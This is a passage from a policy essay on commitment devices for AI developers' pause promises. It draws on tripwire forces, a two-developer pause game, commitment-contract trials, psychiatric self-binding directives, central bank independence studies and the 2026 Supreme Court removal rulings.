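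The political scientist Dan Reiter (2025) doubts that governments use these devices much. He argues in the *Introduction* to *Untied Hands* that leaders fear getting dragged into the wrong war and so keep their freedom to stay out. Even the Soviet system Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which many people describe as a real doomsday machine, did not let computers start a nuclear war. Every alliance since 1945 contains flexible wording about when members must fight, and Reiter finds no clear violations once he allows for that wording. A developer that has kept all its promises may likewise have written them loosely.

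Reiter limits his claim to commitments to go to war. In other fields, he expects people to weigh the value of being believed against the value of flexibility. A mistaken pause would harm a company far less than the wrong war harms a country, so his evidence does not rule out a developer accepting a binding promise.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their statements credible. They can tie their hands, so that they face a penalty, such as voters' anger, only if they fail to follow through. They can also sink costs in advance by spending money they cannot recover whatever they do later, for instance on mobilising troops.

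Suppose a developer would gain 5 by breaking its promise when the trigger is met. If breaking it would also forfeit a bond of 6, the developer does better to keep the promise. If the developer has instead already spent 6 on public audits, it still gains 5 by breaking the promise, so the spending does not bind it. Outsiders can learn something about the developer's intentions from the spending, but only if a company that planned to cheat would have found the audits too expensive.

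In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon admits that the absence of bluffing is puzzling, because some real leaders do bluff. Tying hands involves a similar tradeoff for AI developers. A company that has tied its hands may be locked into a pause that its rivals ignore, whereas one that has only sunk costs can end its pause and resume development.

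Reiter thinks leaders generally prefer sinking costs for this reason. This need not contradict Fearon, whose result is about which signal works better for the leader in a model, while Reiter's claim is about what governments have done. Both signals do seem to impress politicians. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, a survey experiment by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon with members of the Israeli parliament, found that each signal changed how resolved a leader appeared. The experiment measured judgements, though, and politicians might act differently in a crisis.

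### The dispute over tripwire forces

In military strategy, unlike in AI policy, a tripwire is a force too small to stop an attack, stationed where an attacker would have to kill its soldiers. Schelling's example was the garrison of 7,000 Americans in West Berlin. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote, and he believed their deaths would make it impossible for the United States to stay out. The response would be nearly automatic, although it would come from human anger and pride.

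In *The Truth About Tripwires*, Reiter and Poast (2021) argue that tripwire forces do little to deter attacks. Archives opened since Schelling wrote indicate that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev intended to invade West Berlin, so the garrison there had no planned attack to prevent. Soldiers' deaths also do not reliably force a government to act. The United States eventually withdrew after losing peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation when attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 men in 1941.

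Surveys disagree on this point. Michael Tomz found that people disapproved more strongly of a president who backed down from a threat if they read that 20 Americans had died in the first fighting. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward asked more directly about troops stationed abroad and found small effects, effects only in certain situations, or none.

An attacker may also hope to win before help arrives, which strategists call a *fait accompli*. When Kim Il Sung asked Stalin in March 1949 to support an invasion of South Korea, Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there were up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September the North Koreans estimated that 500 to 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim assured him it would be over within days, and insisted on speed so that the Americans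 would have no time to react.

Other things changed between 1949 and 1950, and Reiter and Poast do not claim that the withdrawal was enough to cause the war. But the case shows that a commitment can fail even when the response comes. The United States did go to war over South Korea, but only after the invasion its presence was supposed to prevent.

American leaders may not have wanted a tripwire. In *Tripwire Force Deployments*, Reiter (2025) finds that during the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961 they acted to make their soldiers' deaths less likely, because they feared such deaths might lead to war.

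A pause promise that relies on public outrage has the weaknesses of a tripwire force. Executives can calm people down by explaining the breach, and they can release the model before critics organise, by which time customers may depend on it. Reiter and Poast recommend sending enough troops to change the outcome of the battle. The equivalent for an AI company would be someone with the power to stop a training run, not just protest against it.

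### A pause game for two developers

Xenophon's men committed themselves to fight, and an enemy who sees that an army cannot retreat has reason to keep away. A pausing developer instead commits itself to hold back, which may give a rival who sees it reason to speed up.

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to race or pause. Each gets an invented score for how good the outcome is for it, counting both profit and safety. If both race, each gets 1. If both pause, each gets 3, except that B gets only 0.5 if it is a laggard. If only B races, A gets 0 and B's score varies from case to case.

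| Case | B's result if it races alone | A pauses whatever B does | A pauses only if B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large prize for racing alone | 4 | B races; A gets 0 | B pauses; each gets 3 |
| Small prize for racing alone | 2 | B pauses; each gets 3 | B pauses; each gets 3 |
| B is a laggard | 2 or 4 | B races; A gets 0 | B races; each gets 1 |

With a large prize, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: each company does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. If A stops unconditionally, B gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing, so it races. Even if A's promise is perfectly binding and nobody in the company can restart the training, A gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have had without the promise.

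If the only threat to a developer's plan is temptation, a device that overrules the developer's own later wishes is enough. When the plan fails because of what a rival does, the developer gains from binding itself only if this changes the rival's behavior.

A conditional promise can do that. If A visibly commits to pausing when B pauses and racing when B races, B can no longer get 4. It gets 1 by racing and 3 by pausing, so pausing is its best reply. A will want to race if B does, so the threat to race needs no enforcement. But once B has paused, A could get 4 by racing, so it needs a commitment device to hold it to its promise to pause. Schelling notes that in a similar game, one side has to be able to bind itself to restraint, after which the other can safely go first. If both must choose at the same time, both need enforceable promises.

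B therefore has to see A's promise and whatever enforces it, and A has to see whether B has really paused. Let p be the chance that A notices if B races, and f the chance that A wrongly concludes that a pausing B is racing. B gets 3(1 − f) on average by pausing and p + 4(1 − p) by racing, so it pauses if

p − f ≥ 1/3.

With no false alarms, A has to catch only one secret race in three. If A wrongly accuses B one time in five, it has to catch more than half. The required detection rate also rises with the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 10, A would have to catch B 78% of the time even without false alarms.

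A also gains from a false alarm, because it gets 4 by racing while B pauses. B therefore has good reason to distrust A's judgement, and may agree only if an outsider decides who has paused. The escape clause METR suggested in 2023 leaves this judgement to the developer that wants to carry on.

Schelling suggests dividing an agreement into small steps so that the parties need less trust. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, each may cheat once the other has paid. If they pay in many small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment. Developers could likewise agree to pause a month at a time. This works less well if a company that cheats for one month gains a lead that its rivals cannot close.

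Fear of the race can make the conditional promise harder to believe. Suppose A thinks a race between two companies is so dangerous that it would get −1 if both raced, but 0 if it stayed paused while B raced. B knows that A would rather stay paused, so it may race in the hope that A will not follow. To prevent this, A would have to commit to pausing if B pauses, even though it could safely take the lead, and to racing if B races, even though it would rather stop. A developer that believes its own warnings might refuse to threaten to race.

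With the small prize, an unconditional pause is enough, and A doesn't need to monitor B. B gets 3 by joining A's pause and 2 by racing alone, perhaps because it would share the damage from an accident. B has to see that A has stopped, or believe there is at least a 50% chance that it will. But A has to be right about B's motives, which are harder to observe than a training run. If A mistakes a large prize for a small one and pauses unconditionally, it gets 0. A conditional promise is safer when A is unsure of B's motives and can monitor B.

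People inside the companies generally do not seem to think that if one company paused, the others would follow. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories say no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure." The petition is evidence of what insiders believe, but that belief is also convenient for a company that would rather not stop.

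A laggard, B, is harder to persuade to pause. A joint pause may freeze B in second place with a payoff of only 0.5. B then prefers a race, even if it knows that A will race too. Better monitoring does not help, because B has no doubt about what A will do.

A could pay B to stop. When a race becomes a joint pause, A gains 2 and B loses 0.5, so any payment between 0.5 and 2 leaves both better off. Schelling warns that such payments can be impossible if they would count as evidence of illegal collusion or if shareholders would misunderstand them, and both risks clearly apply when one company pays a competitor to hold back. If A can't pay, someone else, such as a government, would have to make racing at least 0.5 less attractive to B.

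### Threats and extortion

A developer that can make a conditional promise can also make a demand. With the large prize, A could commit to pause only if B pauses and also hands over 1.9 of its gains. B would be left with 1.1, still more than the 1 it would get from a race. A would have used a device meant for joint safety to take nearly all of B's benefit from the pause. If both companies committed to such demands, they would end up racing.

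The same problem arises for AI systems that negotiate with one another. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers whether future systems could make firmer commitments than people can, for instance by inspecting each other's code or building a more powerful system to check their intentions. Firmer commitments could make peaceful agreements more stable, but they would also make threats more effective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists extortion and mistaken commitments among the dangers, and suggests research on limiting systems' ability to commit.

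Monitoring has the same two uses. If A can confirm that B has paused, it can also confirm that B has given in to a threat. Schelling points out that a compulsory secret ballot is a nuisance to voters who want to sell their votes but protects those who fear coercion, because nobody can check how anyone voted.

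## Experiments with people who bind themselves

The models of central banks and rival developers mostly assume that whoever makes a promise knows how strong the later temptation to break it will be. Economists have tested how well people judge this by offering them ways to bind themselves, usually to save money, stop smoking or exercise. Most of these studies are randomised trials, in which researchers choose by lot who gets an offer, so a later difference between the groups is likely to come from the offer and not from the kind of people who wanted it.

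### Locked savings and forfeited deposits

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 clients a savings account that locked their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so the lock was its main attraction, and 202 people (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group that got the offer than in the control group, a difference equal to about 80% of what clients had held at the start.

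A minority of savers produced much of this gain. Half of the accounts never received a second deposit, and only six of the 62 clients who had set a target amount reached it within the year. Marketers also visited a third group and encouraged them to save in ordinary accounts. Clients offered the locked account were more likely than this group to increase their savings, but the difference in average savings could have been due to chance.

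Clients could not change the terms after choosing them. The bank made exceptions only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, and asked for documents in each case. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. An escape clause can evidently stay narrow when someone else checks the excuse, although clients who lost interest could also stop depositing, which was easier than claiming an exception.

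The same bank offered smokers a harsher contract, which Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) describe in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. Smokers paid money into an account for six months and were then due to take a urine test for nicotine. If they failed the test or skipped it, the bank gave their whole balance to charity. Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11%) signed, and they deposited about 550 pesos on average by the end, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

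A year after the offer, the bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test with no deposit at stake. About 9% to 15% of the control group passed, and smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass. The ranges depend on how one counts people who missed the test. But 54 of the 83 signers had already failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. Karlan was also president of stickK.com, which sells commitment contracts online, so results from other teams deserve extra weight.

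### Few people want a strong commitment

Halpern, French and colleagues (2015) compared deposits with plain rewards in a larger American trial, *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*. They enrolled 2,538 employees of the pharmacy company CVS Caremark and their relatives and friends. Some could earn about $800 for quitting. Others had to put up $150 of their own money, which they would get back with about $650 more if they quit. A control group got only the usual advice and free quitting aids.

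| | Accepted the offer | Stayed off cigarettes for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 90.0% | 15.7% |
| Deposit | 13.7% | 10.2% |
| Usual care | – | 6.0% |

Deposits seem to have worked better for the people who were willing to make them. Halpern and colleagues estimate that about one smoker in seven would have accepted either scheme, and that a deposit raised the success rate in this group by 13 percentage points more than a reward did, with a wide margin of error (3 to 23 points). But rewards did better across everyone who got an offer, because so few people would risk their own money.

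In an experiment on sharing personal data, *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) found that 10% of participants paid to commit themselves early, while 14.4% paid to keep their options open and decide later.

A trial with about 4,500 pawnshop borrowers in Mexico City suggests that people who turn down a commitment may still need it. In an ordinary pawn loan, borrowers repay whenever they like within the term, and if they fail, the lender keeps their gold and whatever they have already paid. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) tested a version with three monthly payments and a small fee for paying late. One group got the ordinary loan, a second had to take the monthly version, and a third could choose.

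Only 11% of the borrowers given a choice picked monthly payments, which is at the low end of the 11% to 73% range found in earlier trials of penalties. Yet requiring monthly payments cut defaults by 17.5% and borrowing costs by 19%. Borrowers who would have refused monthly payments saved at least as much as the average borrower. On average, borrowers put their chance of recovering their gold at 92%, although 44% of ordinary loans ended in default. DiTraglia and colleagues suspect that overconfident borrowers saw no need for protection against a default they did not expect, but could not establish this. The lender had little reason to correct them, since monthly payments reduced its estimated profit by 12% to 19% per borrower.

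A developer that is sure its safeguards will be ready in time may refuse a binding pause promise for the same reason. If so, a voluntary scheme would tend to miss some of the companies that most need it. A legal requirement would cover them, though it would also bind companies whose confidence was justified.

Strict terms can discourage people even after they have joined. *Loose knots* (Karlan and Linden, 2025) reports a trial of savings schemes for pupils in 136 Ugandan primary schools. Pupils could not touch their savings until the end of the term. In some schools they then got cash at a small fair selling school supplies, and in others they got vouchers for education only. Pupils saved more when they expected cash. Where the researchers also held a meeting for parents, pupils in the cash scheme bought more supplies and their test scores rose by a modest 0.10 standard deviations. The voucher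 scheme brought no such improvement.

### When a weak commitment does harm

A commitment that is too weak can leave people worse off than having none. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) surveyed 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines and offered half of them an account with fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits. Clients chose their own penalty for falling three deposits behind, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos depending on their goal, and the bank gave the penalties to charity. Of those offered the account, 27% took it, and 80% of these clients chose the minimum penalty.

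The offer raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, almost three times the effect of a locked account like the one in the earlier Philippine trial. But 55% of the clients defaulted and lost 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came right after the opening deposit, which means few defaulters had gained any extra savings.

Suppose that when a deposit falls due, a client would gain 200 pesos' worth of satisfaction by abandoning the plan. A penalty of 250 pesos would keep her saving, but with a penalty of 150 pesos she would abandon the plan, pay the penalty and have no savings. If she had expected the temptation to be worth only 100 pesos, the 150-peso penalty would have seemed large enough when she signed. Raising the penalty to 180 pesos would only increase her loss, unless it put her off signing.

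John found some support for this explanation. Clients who seemed more aware of their own weakness were less likely to open the account, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less. Bad luck explains the results less well, because most clients either stopped at once or completed the plan, and nobody used the penalty-free exit for emergencies.

Even a small penalty helped in the inflation model, but these savers could only keep their commitment or break it, as could a developer that has promised a complete halt. Unlike the savers, the developer could still gain overall by breaking its promise if the penalty were too small.

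People may sign a commitment contract without understanding it. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited often enough over four weeks. Nearly half (49%) chose to make the money depend on at least 12 visits. The researchers also offered the opposite contract, which paid only for fewer than 12 visits. Nearly half of the people who chose the contract for more visits also chose this one, though nobody could want both as a means of self-control.

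Some people who took the contracts may have been confused, or may have liked saying yes. Carrera and colleagues show how such mistakes can inflate demand. If 5% of people really want a contract and everyone chooses wrongly 10% of the time, 14% will take it. When the researchers told gym members about their past attendance and warned them that people there tended to overestimate their visits, fewer took the contracts to visit more often.

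Members randomly assigned to the 12-visit contract made about four more visits, whether or not they had wanted the contract. But 35% of those who took up a contract missed their target, and the researchers' model implies that people who chose the 12-visit contract lost about $19 on average, even after counting the benefits of exercise.

Bettega, Crosetto and colleagues (2025), in *Hard vs. soft commitments*, ran an online risk-taking game with 1,527 people who resembled a gambling company's customers. Asking players to set a firm limit made them take fewer risks, even when the limit turned out not to bind them. This result may not apply to an AI developer that writes an exit into its own pause promise, because the developer knows from the start that it can use the exit.

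### Psychiatric Ulysses contracts

Some people with recurring mental illness make a far more serious commitment, called a psychiatric Ulysses contract or self-binding directive. While well, the patient authorises treatment during a future episode, even if he or she refuses it then. A woman with bipolar disorder may know from experience that mania feels wonderful at first and that she will turn down medication and spend her savings. While well, she can list her early warning signs and ask her doctors to admit her to hospital when those signs appear.

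The Netherlands gave such documents legal force in 2008. The patient and a clinician write down the circumstances that call for treatment, the treatment itself and how long it may last. Patients can sign or revoke the document only while they are competent to decide. When those circumstances arise, clinicians still need a judge to authorise compulsory treatment. Washington State lets patients choose, at signing, whether they can revoke the directive during an episode.

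Gergel and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed survey answers from 565 patients in the United Kingdom and found that 82% supported such directives. Most supporters explained that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. The low demand for deposit contracts suggests that it is easier to approve of the idea in a survey than to agree in advance to have a later refusal overruled.

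Most evidence on outcomes comes from documents that record a patient's wishes without binding the patient. In a French trial with 394 patients, Tinland and colleagues (2022) had people who had experienced mental illness help patients write advance directives. Over the following year, 27% of these patients had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the control group. Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) found almost no difference in an English trial of joint crisis plans with 569 patients, where the rates were 18% with the plans and 20% without. Neither trial can show whether overriding a patient's later refusal helps, because the documents did not authorize doing so.

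Critics object that a patient who refuses treatment early in an episode may still be able to weigh the decision, in which case treating her overrides a competent adult's choice. Waiting until she clearly cannot choose may defeat the purpose of the contract, which was to act early. She may also have signed under pressure from her family or doctors, or have since learned that the drug has bad side effects. The United Nations committee on disability rights goes further and rejects any directive that takes effect because someone else has judged the patient to lack mental capacity.

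Supporters reply that ignoring the contract also overrides the patient, since it sets aside what she decided when she was well. This reply requires a good reason to trust her earlier judgement over her later one, and her illness is that reason.

### From one person to a company

A board that wants to cancel a pause promise is not ill, and it may know more than the board that made the promise. Its members may also be different people who answer to different owners. Holding the company to its earlier decision therefore needs another justification, such as the danger to outsiders or the directors' financial interest in continuing development.

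Penalties also deter less when the people involved change after the promise is made. A smoker who breaks his contract loses his own deposit. If a company forfeits a deposit, its current shareholders pay, including those who bought shares after the promise, and the executive who decided to break the promise may lose little.

Quitting does not put smokers at a competitive disadvantage, so the trials provide little evidence about how a commitment would hold up under pressure from rivals.

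In the Philippine smoking trial, the bank held the money, ran the test and decided who had passed. An AI developer that writes and applies its own pause policy acts as both smoker and bank, and can also change the contract. It could hand the bank's role to an outside body by giving it a large deposit and letting it run the danger tests, provided that later directors could not take the money back or replace the testers.

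## Statistical studies of central banks and independent agencies

Many governments have given control of interest rates, which they are tempted to misuse, to central bankers they cannot easily replace. Because they did so at different times and on different terms, economists can compare what happened to inflation. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because governments choose their own central bank laws. Low inflation in a country with an independent central bank may come from the bank or from whatever made the country want one.

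### How to measure independence

In 1992 Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti published an index that economists still use. They read the central bank laws of 72 countries and scored sixteen provisions from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence). One version of the index gives the provisions these weights:

| Group of provisions | Weight | Example of a score of 1 | Example of a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
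| The governor's job | 20% | Term of more than eight years | Government can dismiss the governor at will |
| Who makes policy | 15% | The bank alone | The government alone |
| Goals | 15% | Stable prices come first, and the bank has the final word in a conflict | The stated goals leave out stable prices |
| Lending to the government | 50% | The bank may not lend | The law sets no limit |

Rules on lending to the government make up half of a country's score because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with new money, whoever the governor is. Rules on dismissing the governor count for very little. If the law allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy and the government changes it to allow dismissal at will, the score falls by only about 0.04.

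Laws are also an imperfect guide to practice. Cukierman and colleagues pointed out that a central bank's real independence depends partly on informal arrangements, the quality of its research department and the personalities of its leaders. They therefore sent a questionnaire to specialists and counted how often each country changed its governor. Between 1950 and 1989, Argentina changed its governor almost once a year, and Iceland about once in thirty years. If governors last less than four or five years on average, most governments will get the chance to pick their own governor.

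In rich countries, inflation was lower where the law gave the central bank more independence. In developing countries, the law made no visible difference, but inflation was higher where central bank governors changed often. This is probably because governments in many poorer countries ignored the law when it constrained them.

Turnover among central bank governors is also an imperfect measure of independence, because a governor who does whatever the finance minister wants may keep the job for decades, and high inflation may itself lead a government to sack the governor. Someone judging an AI developer could still use both kinds of measure, by reading its policy and counting how often the people with the power to halt training leave or lose their jobs.

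### Sixteen rich countries

The best-known result comes from Alesina and Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), which compared sixteen OECD countries from 1955 to 1988. The correlation between central bank independence and average inflation was roughly −0.8, meaning that countries with more independent banks tended to have lower inflation. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent banks and inflation of about 3% a year, while New Zealand and Spain had the least independent banks and inflation of about 8%.

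Alesina and Summers found little sign that political control affected the level or variability of growth, unemployment or real interest rates. This is better than theory predicts, because in Rogoff's model a cautious central banker holds inflation down but allows larger swings in output. One possible explanation is that independent banks also avoid the swings that politicians cause when they stimulate the economy before elections.

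Sixteen countries is a small sample, and researchers have to convert each country's laws into a score for independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* raises doubts about this scoring and adds that some of the samples mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates. The mixing affects Alesina and Summers's data, since most of their countries fixed their currencies to the dollar until the early 1970s. A central bank that has to defend a fixed rate has little room to choose its own inflation rate, however independent it is.

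### Does independence cause low inflation?

In the 1990s, Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron studied inflation in about sixty countries. After they accounted for other factors, including trade, political stability and government debt, central bank independence explained almost none of the differences in inflation between countries. Countries that traded more had lower inflation, and those that had suffered high inflation before tended to suffer it again.

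The economist Adam Posen proposed that central bank independence and low inflation might go together because the financial industry supports both, even if one does not cause the other. Banks lend money for years at a time, and inflation shrinks the value of what borrowers repay. A united and politically strong financial industry therefore lobbies for low inflation and defends the central bank's independence. If the industry is weak, politicians can ignore an independence law or never pass one.

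Simply comparing inflation in countries with and without independent central banks could be misleading. Suppose a strong financial lobby cuts inflation by 4 percentage points and central bank independence has no effect. If 80% of countries with independent banks have such a lobby, and only 20% of the others do, inflation will average 2.4 points lower in the countries with independent banks. A researcher who did not measure the lobby would wrongly attribute the whole difference to central bank independence.

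Posen built an index of financial opposition to inflation. He found that it predicted both central bank independence and inflation, and that independence did not help predict inflation once he accounted for the index. But he could not observe lobbying, so he based the index on indirect signs, such as whether a country was a federation and how many parties held seats in its parliament. These could affect inflation in other ways, for instance by making it harder for a government to spend freely.

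Posen's later test of credibility bears more directly on promises. If people believe an independent bank when it promises to lower inflation, they should quickly accept smaller wage rises, and the bank should be able to keep its promise with less unemployment. Posen compared episodes of falling inflation in rich countries and found that they did no less economic harm in countries with independent banks. This suggests that people waited to see what the bank did, whether or not it was legally independent.

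If Posen is right, an AI developer would gain little from copying a central bank's charter unless people with money or votes at stake also wanted the halt power to survive.

### Reforms before and after

From about 1990, dozens of countries gave their central banks more independence, which let researchers compare each country before and after the change. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Pablo Querubín and James Robinson did this in 2008 and sorted countries by how tightly courts, legislatures and other institutions restrained their leaders. The reforms lowered inflation most where these restraints were moderate.

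Making a central bank legally independent corrects little where political leaders are already strongly restrained, because they have less scope for reckless policies. Where restraints are very weak, the government ignores the new law. Zimbabwe, for example, gave its central bank more legal independence in 1995 and had hyperinflation in the following decade.

They also found that government spending rose in some countries where reform had lowered inflation, which they called a "seesaw effect". Politicians who could no longer use the central bank to reward their supporters appear to have used the budget instead. Similarly, a developer whose safety committee could block releases but not training might put more effort into larger models for internal use.

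The former communist countries give another reason not to rely on legal reform alone. Cukierman, Miller and Neyapti, in *Central Bank Reform, Liberalization and Inflation in Transition Economies*, studied 26 of them and found that their new central banks had more legal independence, on average, than developed countries' central banks had in the 1980s. Legal independence was unrelated to inflation in the early years of market reform, and a relation appeared only in countries that had freed their markets for long enough.

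Older indices of central bank independence gave each country a single score for a whole period, even if its law had changed halfway through, while newer ones follow every reform. Garriga (2016) coded the laws of 182 countries from 1970 to 2012. Masciandaro and Romelli (2018), in *Beyond the Central Bank Independence Veil*, used indices of the newer kind for 65 countries from 1972 to 2014, and Romelli later extended the work to 154 countries.

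Using Garriga's data, Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez found in 2020 that greater legal independence of central banks was associated with lower inflation in 118 developing countries, especially the more democratic ones. These results contradict the earlier finding that legal independence mattered only in rich countries, and fit the idea that it needs support from other institutions to work.

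Comparing a country with its own past controls for lasting traits, such as a public that hates inflation, but not for things that changed along with the law. A government that makes its central bank independent has often just cut its deficit, or agreed to do so in return for an international loan, and either would lower inflation. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled 59 studies in 2010 and found that journals had favoured results showing that independence lowered inflation. They still found an effect after allowing for this, though pooling studies cannot correct a weakness that most of them share.

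### What political pressure does to prices

In 2024, Thomas Drechsel, an economist at the University of Maryland, used archives to count personal contacts between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Contacts do not prove pressure, since a president may call the Fed because of a crisis. But contacts became much more frequent in late 1971, and other records, including White House tapes, show that Richard Nixon was pushing the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, for easier money before the 1972 election.

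Drechsel used that episode to help a statistical model distinguish pressure from other reasons for a meeting. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, eventually raises prices by more than 8% without increasing output. Barro and Gordon's model predicts a similar result once people expect the inflation.

The estimate depends heavily on one president and one chairman, but a study of Donald Trump's Twitter posts supports part of it with different evidence. Francesco Bianchi and colleagues looked at financial markets in the minutes around posts that criticised the Fed and found that traders began to expect slightly lower interest rates. Little else could have changed in so short a time, so the posts probably caused the shift, but the shift shows only what traders expected the Fed to do.

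Nixon did not dismiss Burns. A delegate with a secure job can still give in to a leader's repeated phone calls, so protection from dismissal solves only part of the problem.

### Independent regulators

Governments have also delegated power over telephones, electricity, medicines and competition to independent agencies. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued in the 1990s that they did so largely to make their promises credible. A company will not spend billions on power lines if it expects the next minister to force its prices down after they are built. A regulator whom the minister cannot direct makes the investment safer. Majone argued that this works only if the regulator, like Rogoff's cautious central banker, has different goals from the politicians who appoint it.

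Fabrizio Gilardi scored regulators' legal independence in seventeen European countries and seven fields, using an index modelled on one for central banks. He found that regulators were more independent in fields where governments had to reassure investors, especially utilities newly opened to competition, than in food safety, medicines and the environment.

Governments kept more control over regulators in the fields closest to AI safety, such as food safety, than in fields such as telephone service. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to see strong independent bodies for AI safety. Investors who distrust a telephone regulator can refuse to invest, which gives the government a reason to reassure them. People worried about contaminated food or dangerous AI have less to withhold, so the government has less reason to reassure them.

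Gilardi also found that governments delegated less where many parties or institutions had to agree before policy could change. Their policies were already hard to reverse, so they gained less from an independent regulator. Governments delegated more when they were likely to lose power, which suggests that some wanted to bind their successors rather than themselves, as Seip said of politics in general.

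His studies explain where governments create independent regulators, but not whether those regulators act independently. Martino Maggetti compared European agencies and found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop used a larger sample and found that stronger legal protection was associated with more independence in practice.

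### Two American rulings on dismissal

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided two cases about officials whom the law protected from dismissal. One lost her protection and the other kept hers, at least for now.

Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. A president could remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Trump fired her in March 2025 without alleging any of these grounds and told her only that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

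The Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It held that the FTC exercises executive power, that the Constitution gives all such power to the president, and that he must therefore be able to remove the people who use it. This overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had protected commissioners since 1935. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will.

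Congress never repealed the protection. The president, whom it restrained, ignored it, and the courts then agreed that it had been invalid. The agencies kept their powers, so the president ended up controlling commissioners to whom Congress had delegated power as independent officials. Justice Gorsuch and the dissenters both suggested that Congress might never have granted such broad powers without the protection, and Gorsuch noted that taking them back may require enough votes to override a veto.

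A company could end up in the same position if it gave a safety committee wide powers and a court later struck down the clause protecting the committee's members. The company's charter is subject to corporate law, which the company cannot change.

Lisa Cook is one of seven governors of the Federal Reserve. Governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump became the first president to try to fire a governor when he announced that he was firing Cook over an allegation, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed.

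In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five of the nine Supreme Court justices let Cook remain a Federal Reserve governor while her lawsuit continues. They ruled that the president had to tell her the evidence, give her a way to respond and set a deadline before deciding whether to remove her. They also held that courts can review his reasons and that "cause" sets a substantial threshold, because otherwise any alleged misstep could become a pretext for choosing a "more congenial" governor. Fear of being dismissed on a pretext would affect how governors voted even if the president never dismissed anyone. Similarly, the central banker in Lohmann's model gives way to avoid being overruled.

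The majority cited the Fed's history to justify treating it differently. Chief Justice Roberts traced that history to the Bank of North America, which Congress founded in 1781 after printing so much money that the currency was almost worthless. He wrote that Congress had to "tie its own hands" to be trusted again. The dissenters in Slaughter's case asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should get an exemption. An AI safety regulator with powers like the FTC's would probably not get one.

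Whether the officials kept their posts while their cases were pending mattered almost as much as the rulings. The courts kept Cook in her post, so she went on voting on interest rates. *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026) reports that Slaughter was out of hers because the Court had already allowed her removal. An official who wins back a job after a year has missed every decision made in that time. For a delegate whose task is to stop a particular AI model, that absence could make the eventual victory worthless.

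The ruling left Trump free to try again with a proper procedure. In October he set up a committee to investigate Cook, made up of his chief economic adviser, his nominee for labor secretary and an official he chose to lead another agency, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Cook's lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) gives the hearing date as 14 December. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the mortgage allegation would count as cause. The district court that first kept Cook in her post had held that it probably would not, because the mortgages predated her time at the Fed.

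Protection from dismissal has therefore delayed Trump by more than fifteen months but has not permanently stopped him. Rogoff argued that delay can be enough for a central bank, because surprise inflation works only briefly. Delay would be enough for an AI halt only if it outlasted the pressure to release the model.

### Features that accompany success

Across countries, secure tenure for central bank governors is correlated with low inflation, whether tenure is measured by legal protections, as in rich countries, or by low turnover of governors, as elsewhere. Drechsel's work comes closer to showing a cause, but it measures the harm from political pressure rather than the effect of secure tenure, and Arthur Burns gave way to pressure while he was still chair of the Federal Reserve.

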